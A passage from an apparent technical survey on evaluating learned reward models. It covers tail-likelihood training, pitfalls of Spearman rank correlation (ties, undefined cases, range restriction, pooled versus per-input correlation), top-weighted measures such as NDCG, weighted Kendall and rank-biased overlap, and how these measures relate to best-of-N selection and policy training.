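Tail-likelihood training instead maximises ∫ ln p(t) dt. Because of the logarithm, raising p(t) from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8, so rare high rewards matter far more than they do in the mean. The logarithm can also be written as ln p = −Σ (1 − p)^k / k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Substituting this gives

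∫₀¹ ln p(t) dt = Σ (B(k) − 1) / k

The objective therefore includes the best of k for every k, weighted by 1/k. In practice, the number of samples per input limits how far the sum extends.

The training rule divides the maximum reward among the outputs as credit. At each reward level, the outputs above that level share the credit equally. For outputs with rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, all three share the credit up to 0.2, the top two share it from 0.2 to 0.5, and the best output gets all of it from 0.5 to 0.9. Their credits are about 0.07, 0.22 and 0.62, which add up to the maximum of 0.9 before rounding. Training then subtracts the average credit from each.

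In one experiment, models looked at a screenshot and clicked on the item that an instruction described. With one click, models trained with tail likelihood had success rates similar to those of models trained with RLOO, a standard method that maximises mean reward. But the smaller tail-trained model needed only 8 clicks to match RLOO's success rate with 1,024, and the larger one needed only 4. Each result comes from a single training run, and the extra clicks are useful only if there is a way to identify the correct one.

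Models with similar maximum rewards can differ widely in mean reward. On the task of drawing a box around an object in a photograph, tail-likelihood training and Walder and Karkhanis's method had about the same maximum reward over 1,024 outputs, but tail-likelihood training had a much higher mean reward.

The largest difference was in a task to make C++ programs faster. The reward was the speedup if the new program passed every test and 0 if it didn't, so copying the original program earned exactly 1. Ramasubramanian and colleagues measured speed on a simulated processor that gives the same time on every run, which prevents timing noise from inflating the maximum. RLOO and GRPO both learned to copy, and over 98% of their programs were correct, but their best of 1,024 programs averaged speedups of only 0.96 and 0.98. The tail-trained model's best of 1,024 averaged 7.7. Its mean reward during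 training was also higher, at 2.92 compared with just under 1, so the standard methods failed to maximise even the mean. The tail-trained model wrote incorrect programs more often, but anyone with the tests can discard those.

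## Spearman rank correlation: whether the order is right

Spearman rank correlation compares the reward model's ranking of the outputs with their ranking by black-box reward. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average if the model ranks outputs at random. It doesn't measure how good the outputs are, so five terrible outputs in the right order still have a correlation of 1.

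### The formula, with and without ties

Let aᵢ be an output's place in the model's order, and bᵢ its place when the same k outputs are sorted by reward, highest first. The Spearman correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of places:

ρ = Σ (aᵢ − m)(bᵢ − m) / √(Σ (aᵢ − m)² × Σ (bᵢ − m)²)

where m = (k + 1)/2 is the average place. For a list of five, m = 3.

| Place in the model's order, a | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
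|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 6 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Place by reward, b | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| (a − 3)(b − 3) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The products add up to 6 and both sums of squares are 10, so ρ = 6/10 = 0.6. The short formula given earlier, 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (k(k² − 1)), gives the same result, since the squared differences between a and b add up to 8 and 1 − 48/120 = 0.6.

Outputs with equal rewards each get the average of the places they occupy, as do outputs with equal model scores. If the second output in the table had a reward of 6 instead of 4, the first two outputs would share places 2 and 3, so each would get 2.5. The long formula then gives 5.5/√(10 × 9.5) = 0.564. The short formula gives 0.575, which is slightly wrong because it assumes there are no ties.

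The short formula can produce much larger errors. When all k rewards are equal, the correlation is undefined because the long formula divides by zero. The short formula returns 0.5 for any k, so a script that uses it would report a moderate correlation for every such list. The short formula also fails if an evaluator uses reward ranks from the whole pool instead of recomputing them within the list. If the model's top three outputs rank 10th, 20th and 30th in the pool by reward, their order is perfect, but the short formula gives −282.5.

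Ties in the rewards also put a correlation of 1 out of reach for a model that gives every output a different score. The highest possible value is

√(1 − Σ (t³ − t) / (k³ − k))

where t is the number of outputs in each group with equal rewards. For example, if one of ten programs is correct and the model puts it first, the correlation is only 0.52, although no model without tied scores could do better. With five correct programs out of ten, the limit is 0.87. For a reward that is simply pass or fail, a correlation means little unless the evaluator reports this limit too.

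### All places count alike

Swapping the first two outputs of a perfectly ordered list of five lowers the correlation to 0.9, and so does swapping the last two, even though only the first swap changes the output that an application would use.

Spearman correlation is 0 for a model that ranks the worst of five outputs first and the other four in the correct order. It is also 0 for a model that ranks the best output first and the other four in reverse order.

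Longer lists make the problem worse. If a model orders a pool of 100 outputs perfectly except that it puts the worst one first, that output is 99 places from where it belongs and each of the others is one place off. The squared differences add up to 99² + 99 = 9,900, so the correlation is 1 − 59,400/999,900 = 0.94, although the top-1 choice is the worst in the pool. A model that always put the best output first and ordered the other 99 at random would have an average correlation of only 0.03, but its top-1 reward would be the highest in the pool. Measures such as NDCG address this by giving the top places more weight.

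### Short lists are coarse and noisy

With five outputs and no ties, the correlation can take only 21 values, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. With three outputs it can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.

For k outputs in random order, the correlation has a standard deviation of 1/√(k − 1), which is 0.5 for five outputs and 0.33 for ten. Of the 120 possible orders of five outputs, eight have a correlation of 0.8 or more, so a model that ranks at random reaches 0.8 about once in 15 lists. A single short list is therefore very weak evidence of how well a model ranks outputs.

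Averaging over many inputs solves this problem. For 1,000 independent lists of five in random order, the standard deviation of the mean correlation is 0.5/√1,000, or about 0.016.

### Inputs with no defined correlation

Evaluation software usually returns "not a number" (NaN) for an input's rank correlation when all its rewards or all its scores are equal, and evaluators leave such inputs out of the average, which biases it. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) calls this the NaN problem. The paper studied automatic translation metrics, which score translations in place of human raters, and found that ties were common in the human ratings as well. For English to German, raters gave equal scores to 53% of the pairs of translations of the same text, mostly because neither translation had any errors.

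Deutsch and colleagues also showed that this problem can be exploited. They rounded the scores of one strong metric into a few equal-width buckets. Translations of similar quality, which are the hardest to order, then often had identical scores, and some texts dropped out of the average. The mean correlation rose by a large margin, although the metric had only become coarser. They used Kendall's τ, another rank correlation based on the number of pairs in the right and wrong order, but Spearman correlation is undefined for the same inputs.

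The bias can arise without manipulation when generators produce their own lists. Suppose generator A returns five perfect outputs for 60 of 100 inputs. For the same 60 inputs, generator B returns one perfect output followed by four equally bad ones, which gives a correlation of 0.71. Both generators average a correlation of 0.2 on the other 40 inputs. The evaluator drops A's 60 best lists and reports 0.2 for A and 0.50 for B.

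The evaluator should treat the two causes of an undefined correlation separately. If the rewards are all equal, the evaluator should leave the input out for every model, as with the normalised top-1 reward. Counting the correlation as 0 here would, as Deutsch and colleagues point out, penalise a scorer for giving equal scores to equally good outputs. If the rewards differ but the model's scores are all equal, the model has failed to distinguish the outputs, and 0 is a fair result. In either case the evaluator should report how many inputs were affected.

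Deutsch and colleagues prefer a form of ranking accuracy to the correlation. It is the share of all pairs that the scorer either orders correctly or correctly scores as equal, and it is always defined. They illustrate it with six outputs whose rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One scorer gets all the ties right but swaps the best two outputs, while another never gives equal scores but orders every untied pair correctly. Their accuracies are 0.93 and 0.60, and their Spearman correlations are 0.92 and 0.85. But the second scorer is the right choice for someone who wants only the best output. To avoid penalising scorers that rarely give exact ties, they also count two scores as equal when the difference between them is below a chosen threshold.

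### A selected list has a narrow range of rewards

The same small errors lower the correlation more when the outputs are similar in quality. Suppose a model ranks ten outputs correctly except that it swaps the best with the second-best, the third-best with the fourth-best, and so on. The correlation is 0.94 over all ten outputs, 0.6 over the model's top four and −1 over its top two.

Statisticians call this effect range restriction. The table shows its size for a large pool in which scores and rewards are jointly normal. It uses the Pearson correlation, which has a simple formula in this case.

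| Correlation in the whole pool | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation in the top 10% by model score | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

A correlation of 0.4 over a top-k list may come from a better model than a correlation of 0.6 over a whole pool. This problem arose in practice in translation research. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) reports that metrics had a correlation as high as 0.9 with human judgement over a large group of translation systems, but appeared reliable only for telling good output from poor. Researchers mostly wanted to use them to compare systems of similar quality.

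Evaluators can also deliberately widen the range of rewards they test on. *Trajectory balance* (2022) trained flow networks to generate strings of 120 bits, and measured the Spearman correlation between probability and reward on strings spread roughly evenly over the possible rewards. This is a good test of whether a model has learned the overall shape of the reward, but it isn't comparable with a correlation over a top-k list.

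In *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*, Atanackovic and Bengio (2024) studied models whose outputs were small graphs, each a set of up to seven coloured points joined by lines. They held back about 10% of the 72,296 graphs for testing and computed the rank correlation over both the whole test set and its 100 best graphs. They also recorded the average rank, counting from zero, that each model gave to the graphs with the highest possible reward.

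| Task | Model | Whole test set | Best 100 | Average rank of optimal graphs (best possible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliques | Scorer trained on rewards | 0.92 | 0.66 | 21.5 (7) |
| Cliques | Distilled generator | 0.93 | 0.83 | 13.3 (7) |
| Neighbours | Scorer trained on rewards | 0.98 | 0.87 | 23.5 (23.5) |
| Counting | Scorer trained on rewards | 0.98 | 0.44 | 3.0 (3) |
| Counting | Flow network trained on stored graphs | 0.95 | 0.24 | 62.7 (3) |

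The distilled generator learned to copy the exact probability of each step in building a graph. On the cliques task, the hardest of the three, the generator was almost level with the scorer over the whole test set but clearly ahead on the best 100 graphs. Some of this lead may be unfair, because the researchers calculated those probabilities from all the graphs, including the test set.

The scorer's correlation of 0.44 on the counting task is low but probably the highest possible. The scorer put all seven optimal graphs in the first seven places, but many graphs have equal rewards because the reward depends only on how many points there are of each colour. If the other 93 graphs all share the next-highest reward, the formula for the limit gives 0.442. For the neighbours task, with 48 optimal graphs and 52 others, it gives 0.865. Both match the reported results, so the drop from 0.98 on these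 two tasks appears to come from tied rewards alone. The flow network's correlation of 0.24 on the counting task also reflects mistakes, because the network ranked many worse graphs above the optimal ones.

If each model generates its own list, the outputs and their range of rewards differ between models. One very bad output, correctly ranked last, can then raise a model's correlation, as it did for the baseline in the "moorpark" example. To compare how well the models rank, the evaluator can combine the lists and have every model score all the outputs.

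### One correlation per input, or one for all outputs

In the earlier example with two inputs, a model that ranked both pairs backwards still had a pooled correlation of 0.6, because it scored the easy input's outputs above the hard input's. Pooling can also hide a perfect order within each input, as with model B below. The rewards are 1, 2 and 3 for the hard input's outputs, and 7, 8 and 9 for the easy input's.

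| | Scores on the hard input | Scores on the easy input | Pooled correlation | Mean correlation per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.88 | undefined |
| Model B | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.20 | 1 |

Model A is useless for choosing an output, while model B always chooses the best one. A scorer trained on comparisons can easily resemble model B, because the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't determine how scores for one input compare with scores for another.

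*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) reports a real version of model A. The organisers of a translation contest had included a scorer that saw only the source text, so it gave every translation of a text the same score. Its pooled Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.262 for English to German, which put it 13th of 26 scorers. The word-matching metric BLEU was 22nd with 0.149. When Dilanni and Deutsch computed the correlation separately for each text and averaged the results, the source-only scorer got 0 and came joint last, and BLEU got 0.196.

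Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared a judge's correlation with reference scores to its performance in best-of-N selection. The judge, GPT-5, scored four responses to each of 5,000 chat prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores had a pooled Pearson correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Most of the variance was between prompts (74% for the judge and 81% for the reference), and subtracting each prompt's mean from its scores lowered the correlation to 0.27. Choosing the response with the highest judge score achieved 21% of the possible gain over a random choice. The judge picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

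Ties contributed to the weak result, because the judge used only about 20 different scores and gave equal scores to 67% of the pairs. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, Landesberg asked the same judge to compare the two responses in each pair directly. Ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible gain achieved rose from 21% to 61%. These figures somewhat overstate the judge's ability, because 500 of the pairs contained a deliberately unhelpful response, but they show that the judge could distinguish many responses it had scored equally.

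The two calculations can also disagree about good scorers. In the English-to-German results of *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), one version of the metric MetricX ranks first per input, with a Pearson correlation of 0.468, but fifth in the pooled results, with 0.501. Another version ranks first in the pooled results, with 0.575, but third per input, with 0.460. The two versions differ by only 0.008 per input, so the pooled gap of 0.074 exaggerates how much they differ in choosing between translations of the same text.

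A pooled correlation is appropriate if the application compares outputs for different inputs. For example, a company might have one draft reply for each of 1,000 customers and want people to check the 50 worst. The model then has to recognise hard inputs, and a per-input correlation would not measure whether it can.

### Order without spacing or scale

Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the scores and rewards, not their exact values. This is useful when the units are arbitrary, but it means that a trivial mistake can count as much as a serious one. Suppose one input has two outputs with rewards of 100 and 50, and another has two with rewards of 70.1 and 70. A model that orders only one pair correctly has a mean correlation of 0, whichever pair it gets wrong.

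Dilanni and Deutsch propose a measure that accounts for the size of the differences. For each pair of outputs for the same input, they take the difference in score and the difference in reward, then compute a single Pearson correlation over the pairs from all inputs. In the example, this correlation would be close to 1 for the first model if its scores for the second pair were nearly equal. A scorer that sees only the source text gets 0, as it should. Another scorer, which saw only the translation and so could judge little beyond its style, came 11th by the average of the Pearson correlations for each text, but 16th by the new measure. However, one extreme reward can distort the result for the whole dataset.

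A flow network's probabilities have to be proportional to the rewards, so the spacing between rewards matters as well as their order. Several studies have tested such networks by the Spearman correlation between log-probability and reward on held-out data. Shen and colleagues object that this correlation can be 1.0 even when the network samples from the wrong distribution.

In the earlier example with rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the target probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A generator whose probabilities are proportional to the cube of the reward produces the four outputs with probabilities 0.64, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.01. The order is correct, so the correlation is 1, but the best output appears too often and the worst too rarely.

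The Pearson correlation between log-probability and log-reward, which Whitammer and colleagues used for molecules, has the same problem. They observe that a perfect network has a correlation of 1, because the two logarithms differ only by a constant. The cubed generator also has a correlation of 1, since its points lie on a straight line too. The line's slope is 3 for this generator and 1 for a perfect network, so the slope is worth reporting beside the correlation. Shen and colleagues cite a slope of 0.58 for an earlier flow network that designed molecules, which means that it sampled poor molecules too often.

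The spacing between rewards also matters when an output's reward is the sum of many smaller ones. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained reward models for simulated robots on comparisons between short stretches of movement. The models score each step, and the robot then learns to increase its total reward. The researchers chose Spearman as their main measure for single steps because, in their view, comparisons determine only the order of rewards. But they warn that a model with a high correlation over single steps can still put whole behaviours in the wrong order.

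For example, suppose one behaviour has true step rewards of 10, 1 and 2, and another has 3, 4 and 5. The first has the higher total, 13 against 12. If a learned model predicts 6, 1 and 2 for the first behaviour and the exact rewards for the second, the rank correlation over the six steps is 1. But the predicted totals are 9 and 12, so training would favour the wrong behaviour.

*LEMUR* also reports the opposite case. Its table compares three methods on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using Kendall's τ to measure how well they rank whole behaviours.

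| Method | Spearman correlation, single steps | Kendall's τ, whole behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| LEMUR | 0.945 | 0.914 |
| FPbRL | 0.648 | 0.933 |
| PbMORL | 0.512 | 0.347 |

FPbRL is much worse than LEMUR on single steps but just as good on whole behaviours. Errors on single steps can cancel out in the total, and differences between whole behaviours may be larger than the errors that remain. Adikari and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of measure.

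### What the correlation is still good for

Over a whole pool, the Spearman correlation exactly determines how well a model chooses between two random outputs, if quality is measured by rank. Draw two outputs, keep the one with the higher model score, and divide its rank by reward, counted from the worst, by the pool size plus one. If there are no ties, the expected result is

1/2 + ρ/6

This follows from the earlier estimate of expected top-1 reward for N = 2, where each step up the ranking by score adds the same amount to an output's weight. The estimate is 2/3 for a perfect order, 1/2 for a random one and 1/3 for a reversed one. For the pool of 100 with the worst output ranked first, it is 0.657, close to a perfect model's 0.667. At N = 64, however, the same model would return the worst output 64% of the time. Rank correlation is therefore a good guide to top-1 reward when N is small,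 but a poor one when N is large.

Spearman rank correlation is useful when the order of the whole list matters. A laboratory that tests proteins in the model's order, without knowing when its money will run out, benefits from a good order throughout. Rank correlation is also the only one of the four measures that works when people can rank outputs but can't rate them on a scale.

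## Rank measures that give the top places more weight

Swapping the two best outputs lowers the Spearman correlation just as much as swapping the two worst. Reciprocal rank, normalised discounted cumulative gain, weighted Kendall correlation and rank-biased overlap penalise the swap at the top more.

### Reciprocal rank

The reciprocal rank of the chosen output is 1 divided by its place in the pool by black-box reward. It is 1 if the model chose the best output, 1/2 if it chose the second best, and 1/100 if it chose the worst of 100. The model that put the worst of 100 outputs first and ordered the rest perfectly has a Spearman correlation of 0.94 but a reciprocal rank of 0.01.

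Outputs below first place don't affect the result, and neither does the size of the rewards. The size of the pool does, so a random choice averages 0.46 with five outputs and 0.05 with 100.

In web search, reciprocal rank usually means 1 divided by the position of the first relevant document in the ranker's list. This can differ from 1 divided by the reward rank of the model's top choice. For example, if the rewards in model order are 6, 4, 9, 1 and 2, the model's top choice has the second-highest reward, which gives 1/2, but the output with the highest reward is in third place, which gives 1/3.

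### Normalised discounted cumulative gain

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) uses the whole list and the size of the rewards. Let gᵣ be the gain, usually the reward, of the output that the model puts in place r. Then

DCG = Σ gᵣ / log₂(1 + r)

and NDCG is this sum divided by the sum for the best possible order. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures*, explain that the weights originally reflected the falling chance that a person looks at a search result further down the page.

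Suppose five outputs have gains of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The weights for the five places are 1, 0.63, 0.5, 0.43 and 0.39, and a perfect order has a DCG of 7.32. Swapping the first two outputs gives an NDCG of 0.950, and swapping the last two gives 0.994, whereas Spearman's correlation penalizes both swaps equally. NDCG values look high even for poor orders, since a random order averages 0.81 and a fully reversed list gets 0.61.

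A better scale subtracts the average DCG of a random order, which is the mean gain times the sum of the weights:

(DCG − random average) / (best DCG − random average)

On this scale, the two swaps score 0.74 and 0.97, and a random order averages 0. The reversed list scores exactly −1 in this example because the gains are symmetric around their mean. The normalised top-1 reward is the same formula with a weight of 1 for first place and 0 for all the others.

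The rescaled version also avoids two problems with the reward's units. Adding 10 to every gain raises the plain NDCG of the reversed list from 0.61 to 0.92, although the order is the same. If some rewards are negative, as in GROOT's tagging task, the best DCG can be zero or negative.

Plain NDCG gives even higher values on long lists. If half of the outputs have a gain of 1 and the rest have 0, the worst possible order gets 0.54 with 10 outputs, 0.74 with 1,000 and 0.89 with a million. Wang and colleagues prove that NDCG with these weights approaches 1 for every ranker as the list grows. They also prove, under mild conditions, that it gives the same one of two substantially different rankers the higher value on almost all large datasets, so it can show which of two models is better even when both values are close to 1.

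For a top-k list, the best possible order used for comparison should come from the whole pool. Suppose a pool has rewards of 10, 9, 8, 3, 2 and 1, and the model's top three are the outputs worth 3, 2 and 1, in that order. The list scores 0.24 when compared with the best three outputs in the pool, but a perfect 1 when compared only with the best order of the three outputs it contains.

### Weighted Kendall correlation

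Kendall's τ is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of pairs. A weighted version gives some pairs more influence. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) weights a pair in places i and j by 1/(i + j). In a list of five, the top pair has a weight of 1/3 and the bottom pair has 1/9. Swapping the top two outputs lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.64, and swapping the bottom two lowers it to 0.88, whereas plain τ is 0.8 in both cases. Unlike NDCG, the weighted version still gives −1 for a reversed list and an average of 0 for a random one.

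The places can come from the model's order or from the order by reward, and the choice can change the correlation a great deal. If a model puts the worst of five outputs first and the others in the right order, its correlation is 0.41 with places from the order by reward, because the misplaced output belongs in last place, where pairs have little weight. With places from the model's order, the correlation is −0.03. Places from the model's order are the right ones for judging how well a model chooses.

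### Rank-biased overlap

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) compares two lists by the outputs they share near the top. The agreement at depth d, written A_d, is the number of outputs that appear in the first d places of both lists, divided by d. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, give the definition in a form equivalent to

RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) A_d, summed over d = 1, 2, 3 and so on

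where p, called the persistence, lies between 0 and 1. With p = 0.8, the agreement at depth 1 has 20% of the weight, depth 2 has 16%, and each further depth has 80% of the weight of the one before. Identical lists get 1, and lists with nothing in common get 0.

The two lists don't have to contain the same outputs, so an evaluator can compare a model's top-k list with the k best outputs in the pool. Spearman correlation can't detect outputs missing from the list. In the earlier example, where the model's top three rank 10th, 20th and 30th in the pool, Spearman correlation is 1, but agreement with the true top three is 0 at every depth.

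If both lists break ties by the order of outputs in a file, outputs with tied rewards line up and the overlap is too high. Corsi and Urbano give a formula that averages the overlap over all ways of breaking the ties. It suits cases where one list is the reference, as the order by reward is here. If two outputs tie for the highest reward and the model ranks one of them first, the agreement at depth 1 is then 1/2.

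The table applies each measure to five outputs with gains of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. An order of 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 means the model put the second-best output first. The Kendall weights depend on each output's place in the model's order. RBO uses p = 0.8 and an agreement of 1 beyond fifth place.

| Model's order | Spearman | Reciprocal rank | NDCG | Weighted Kendall | RBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.950 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
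| 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.994 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 1, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.891 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| 5, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.720 | −0.03 | 0.65 |
| Random (average) | 0 | 0.46 | 0.805 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.610 | −1 | 0.53 |

### An NDCG of 0.918 and a Spearman correlation of 0.257

Personalized RewardBench tests whether a reward model prefers the response that suits a particular user. To check that the benchmark is useful, Ma and colleagues ranked reward models by their accuracy on it and compared that ranking with one based on best-of-N selection (N = 16). A language model that knew each user's requirements scored the chosen responses. The two rankings had an NDCG of 0.918 and a Spearman correlation of 0.257.

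Only six reward models were in the comparison. Sorting them by mean accuracy over the benchmark's three subject areas reproduces both figures.

| Reward model | Mean accuracy | Place on the benchmark | Place in best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 2 | 5 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% | 4 | 4 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 5 | 6 |
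| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 6 | 2 |

The benchmark puts the best model first but the second-best model last. The second-best model's position lowers NDCG only slightly because Ma and colleagues use gains of 2^rel − 1, where rel is 6 for the best model and 1 for the worst, so the gains are 63, 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1. Any order that puts the best model first scores at least 0.899, and no other order scores more than 0.875. If the best model is first and the other five are in random order, the average score is 0.944, which is higher than the benchmark's 0.918.

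The high NDCG therefore shows little except that the benchmark ranked the best of the six models first, which a random order does one time in six. About one random order in three has a Spearman correlation of at least 0.257. Ma and colleagues argue that their rankings are reliable because each accuracy comes from roughly 1,000 pairs of responses per subject area. This many pairs makes each accuracy fairly precise, but the comparison of rankings still includes only six models.

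The benchmark did score higher than two older ones, which had NDCGs of 0.659 and 0.702. Both scores are below 0.899, so neither older benchmark can have ranked the best model first. Both are also close to 0.699, the average for a random order.

The RBO of 0.573 in the same comparison understates how closely the rankings agree. Ma and colleagues stop the sum at the sixth place, so even identical rankings would score only 0.738. Including the later depths, where both lists contain all six models, raises the result to 0.835.

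### Choosing designs from a fixed dataset

Tan and colleagues found that the quality of the best proposed design is more closely related to how well a model orders designs than to the model's mean squared error. They measured the ordering with their own metric, the area under the precision–coverage curve (AUPCC).

AUPCC is the area under the curve of precision against coverage, which are computed for each k from 1 to N, the number of designs in the test set. Precision is the share of the true top k that the model also ranks in its top k, and coverage is k/N. This precision is the same as the agreement in RBO, but AUPCC gives every depth about the same weight. It still favours the top somewhat, because one wrong design changes the precision more when k is small. For a large test set, AUPCC is about 1 for a perfect order, 0.5 for a random order and 0.31 for a reversed order.

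Tan and colleagues trained five kinds of model eight times each on five tasks. They tested the models on high-scoring designs withheld from training. They then searched for designs with high model scores and recorded the best true score among the final designs. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each measure and that best score. A positive number means that models with better test results tended to lead to better designs.

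| Task | Mean squared error | AUPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Ant (robot body) | 0.161 | 0.257 |
| D'Kitty (robot body) | 0.243 | 0.503 |
| Superconductor | −0.116 | 0.101 |
| TF Bind 8 (DNA) | −0.239 | 0.520 |
| TF Bind 10 (DNA) | −0.573 | −0.087 |

AUPCC does better on every task, with an average of 0.26 compared with −0.10, but it isn't a strong predictor. With 40 independent runs, a useless measure would have correlations with a standard deviation of 0.16, so only the results for D'Kitty and TF Bind 8 are clearly above zero. Runs of the same method tend to resemble each other, so the evidence for even these two is weaker than that calculation implies. The paper gives two values for D'Kitty, 0.503 in its table and 0.64 in its text.

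Squared error may have done poorly partly because the predictions and true scores were on different scales. On Ant, two methods had errors of about 160,000, which suggests such a mismatch, while the other three had errors of about 9. Yet the two methods with large errors found designs with best scores of 0.915 and 0.891, compared with 0.273 for plain gradient ascent, one of the three with small errors. Ranking measures have the practical advantage of being unaffected by differences in scale. However, the comparison may understate how useful squared error is when the scales match.

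Tan and colleagues also trained models with losses that reward correct order. Their best version used the ListNet loss and had the best average rank among 22 methods. On Ant, its AUPCC was 0.474, slightly worse than a random order, but its best design scored 0.949. COMs, another method, had a much higher AUPCC, 0.744, but a lower best score, 0.916.

A good measure doesn't necessarily make a good training loss. In a comparison of ten losses, ListNet had an average rank of 2.0 and squared error had one of 3.9. The two losses based on NDCG did worse, with average ranks of 6.8 and 7.3. Tan and colleagues suggest that their simple network may not have been able to benefit from the more complex losses.

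### Near-optimal designs and the limits of the data

*On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a later theoretical paper, measures ranking error only on the comparisons that matter most for finding a good design. It calls a design near-optimal if its reward is within ε of the best possible. The ranking error is the probability that a model scores a random near-optimal design no higher than a random worse one. Mistakes between two poor designs or between two near-optimal ones don't count.

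Low squared error limits this ranking error only if the two groups are well separated. Suppose every near-optimal design beats every worse one by at least γ. To put such a pair in the wrong order, the model must be wrong by at least γ/2 on one of the two designs. It follows that

ranking error ≤ (4/γ²) × (squared error on near-optimal designs + squared error on the rest)

If both squared errors are 0.01, the limit is 0.32 for γ = 0.5 but 8 for γ = 0.1, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. When rewards vary continuously, some designs fall just above the threshold and others just below it, so γ is close to zero.

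Training a model to order pairs gives an upper limit on error that doesn't contain γ. Lyu and colleagues conclude that ranking is better than regression when γ is small, the model orders its training pairs well and the training data are reasonably similar to the best designs. However, they compare two upper limits, and a high upper limit for regression doesn't prove that its actual error is high.

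The limit for ranking grows with the average distance between the near-optimal designs and the training data. Lyu and colleagues infer that no method is reliable when the best designs are far from anything in the dataset. Their formula alone doesn't prove this, because it too is only an upper limit. It also includes the full width of the dataset, so it can exceed 1 even when good designs are close by.

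A simpler argument supports their conclusion. Suppose two reward functions agree on all the training data but rank two designs far from that data in opposite orders. A method that uses only the data must give the same ranking for both functions, so it is wrong for one of them. Only an assumption about the reward function, such as smoothness, can justify preferring one order, and the data can't confirm that the assumption holds that far away.

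Lyu and colleagues illustrate the problem on the Branin function, a standard test function with two inputs and three equally good optima. They trained models on the worst 60% of designs, then measured the ranking error as they included designs farther from the training data. The error rose for all three methods they tested. It was lowest for their own method, which trains mainly on pairs with one design from the best part of the dataset and one from the rest.

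### The cost of giving the top more weight

A measure that concentrates on the top places uses less of the information in each list, so its results are noisier. Suppose a model ranks lists of 100 outputs at random, the rewards are evenly spaced, and each measure is scaled so that a random ranking scores 0 on average and a perfect one scores 1. The standard deviation for a single list is 0.10 for Spearman correlation, 0.16 for NDCG and 0.58 for top-1 reward. To estimate the average equally precisely, an evaluator needs about 2.6 times as many inputs for NDCG as for Spearman, and about 34 times as many for top-1 reward.

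Focusing on too few top designs can also harm training. In their main experiments, Lyu and colleagues treated the best 20% of the training designs as near-optimal. When they used only the best 5%, results were worse on all five tasks, and the superconductor score fell from 0.506 to 0.405. They attribute this to too little training signal.

The weights are also partly arbitrary, and changing them can change which model scores higher. In the table of five outputs, one model puts the best output first and the other four in reverse order, while another only swaps the first two. The first model has the higher RBO with p = 0.8 (0.81 to 0.80), but the second has the higher RBO with p = 0.9 (0.90 to 0.88). In the comparison of six reward models, the weighted Kendall correlation is 0.341 when the places come from the benchmark's order and 0.277 when they come from best-of-16.

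Wang and colleagues show that NDCG reliably distinguishes rankers on large datasets if its weights fall with rank r more slowly than 1/r, but not if they fall substantially faster. Many sets of weights meet this condition, and their results do not show that logarithmic weights are the best.

The application can sometimes determine the weights. Suppose a laboratory tests outputs in the model's order, with a 20% chance after each test that its money runs out. It always runs the first test, reaches the second with probability 0.8 and the third with probability 0.64. With these probabilities as weights, DCG is the expected total reward of the outputs tested. If the gains are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, swapping the first two outputs lowers this total by 0.2, because their order matters only if the laboratory stops after one test. Swapping the last two lowers it by 0.10.

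## Whether the measures predict the result of training a policy

People often test a learned reward model because they plan to train a policy with it. A test on stored outputs can predict the result of training badly, because training changes which outputs the policy produces and uses the size of the model's scores as well as their order.

### Why training differs from ranking a fixed pool

Policy training usually tries to raise the mean model score without moving too far from the starting policy π₀. If β is the strength of the penalty on KL divergence, the policy with the best trade-off gives each output y a probability proportional to

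π₀(y) × e^(s(y)/β)

Suppose three outputs are equally probable at the start and have true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. Model A scores them 0, 0.5 and 1, and model B scores them 0, 0.9 and 1. Both models order the outputs perfectly, so they have the same results on all four measures and in best-of-N selection. But with β = 0.25, the best policy for model A has a mean true reward of 0.93, compared with 0.79 for model B, because model B gives the two better outputs similar scores.

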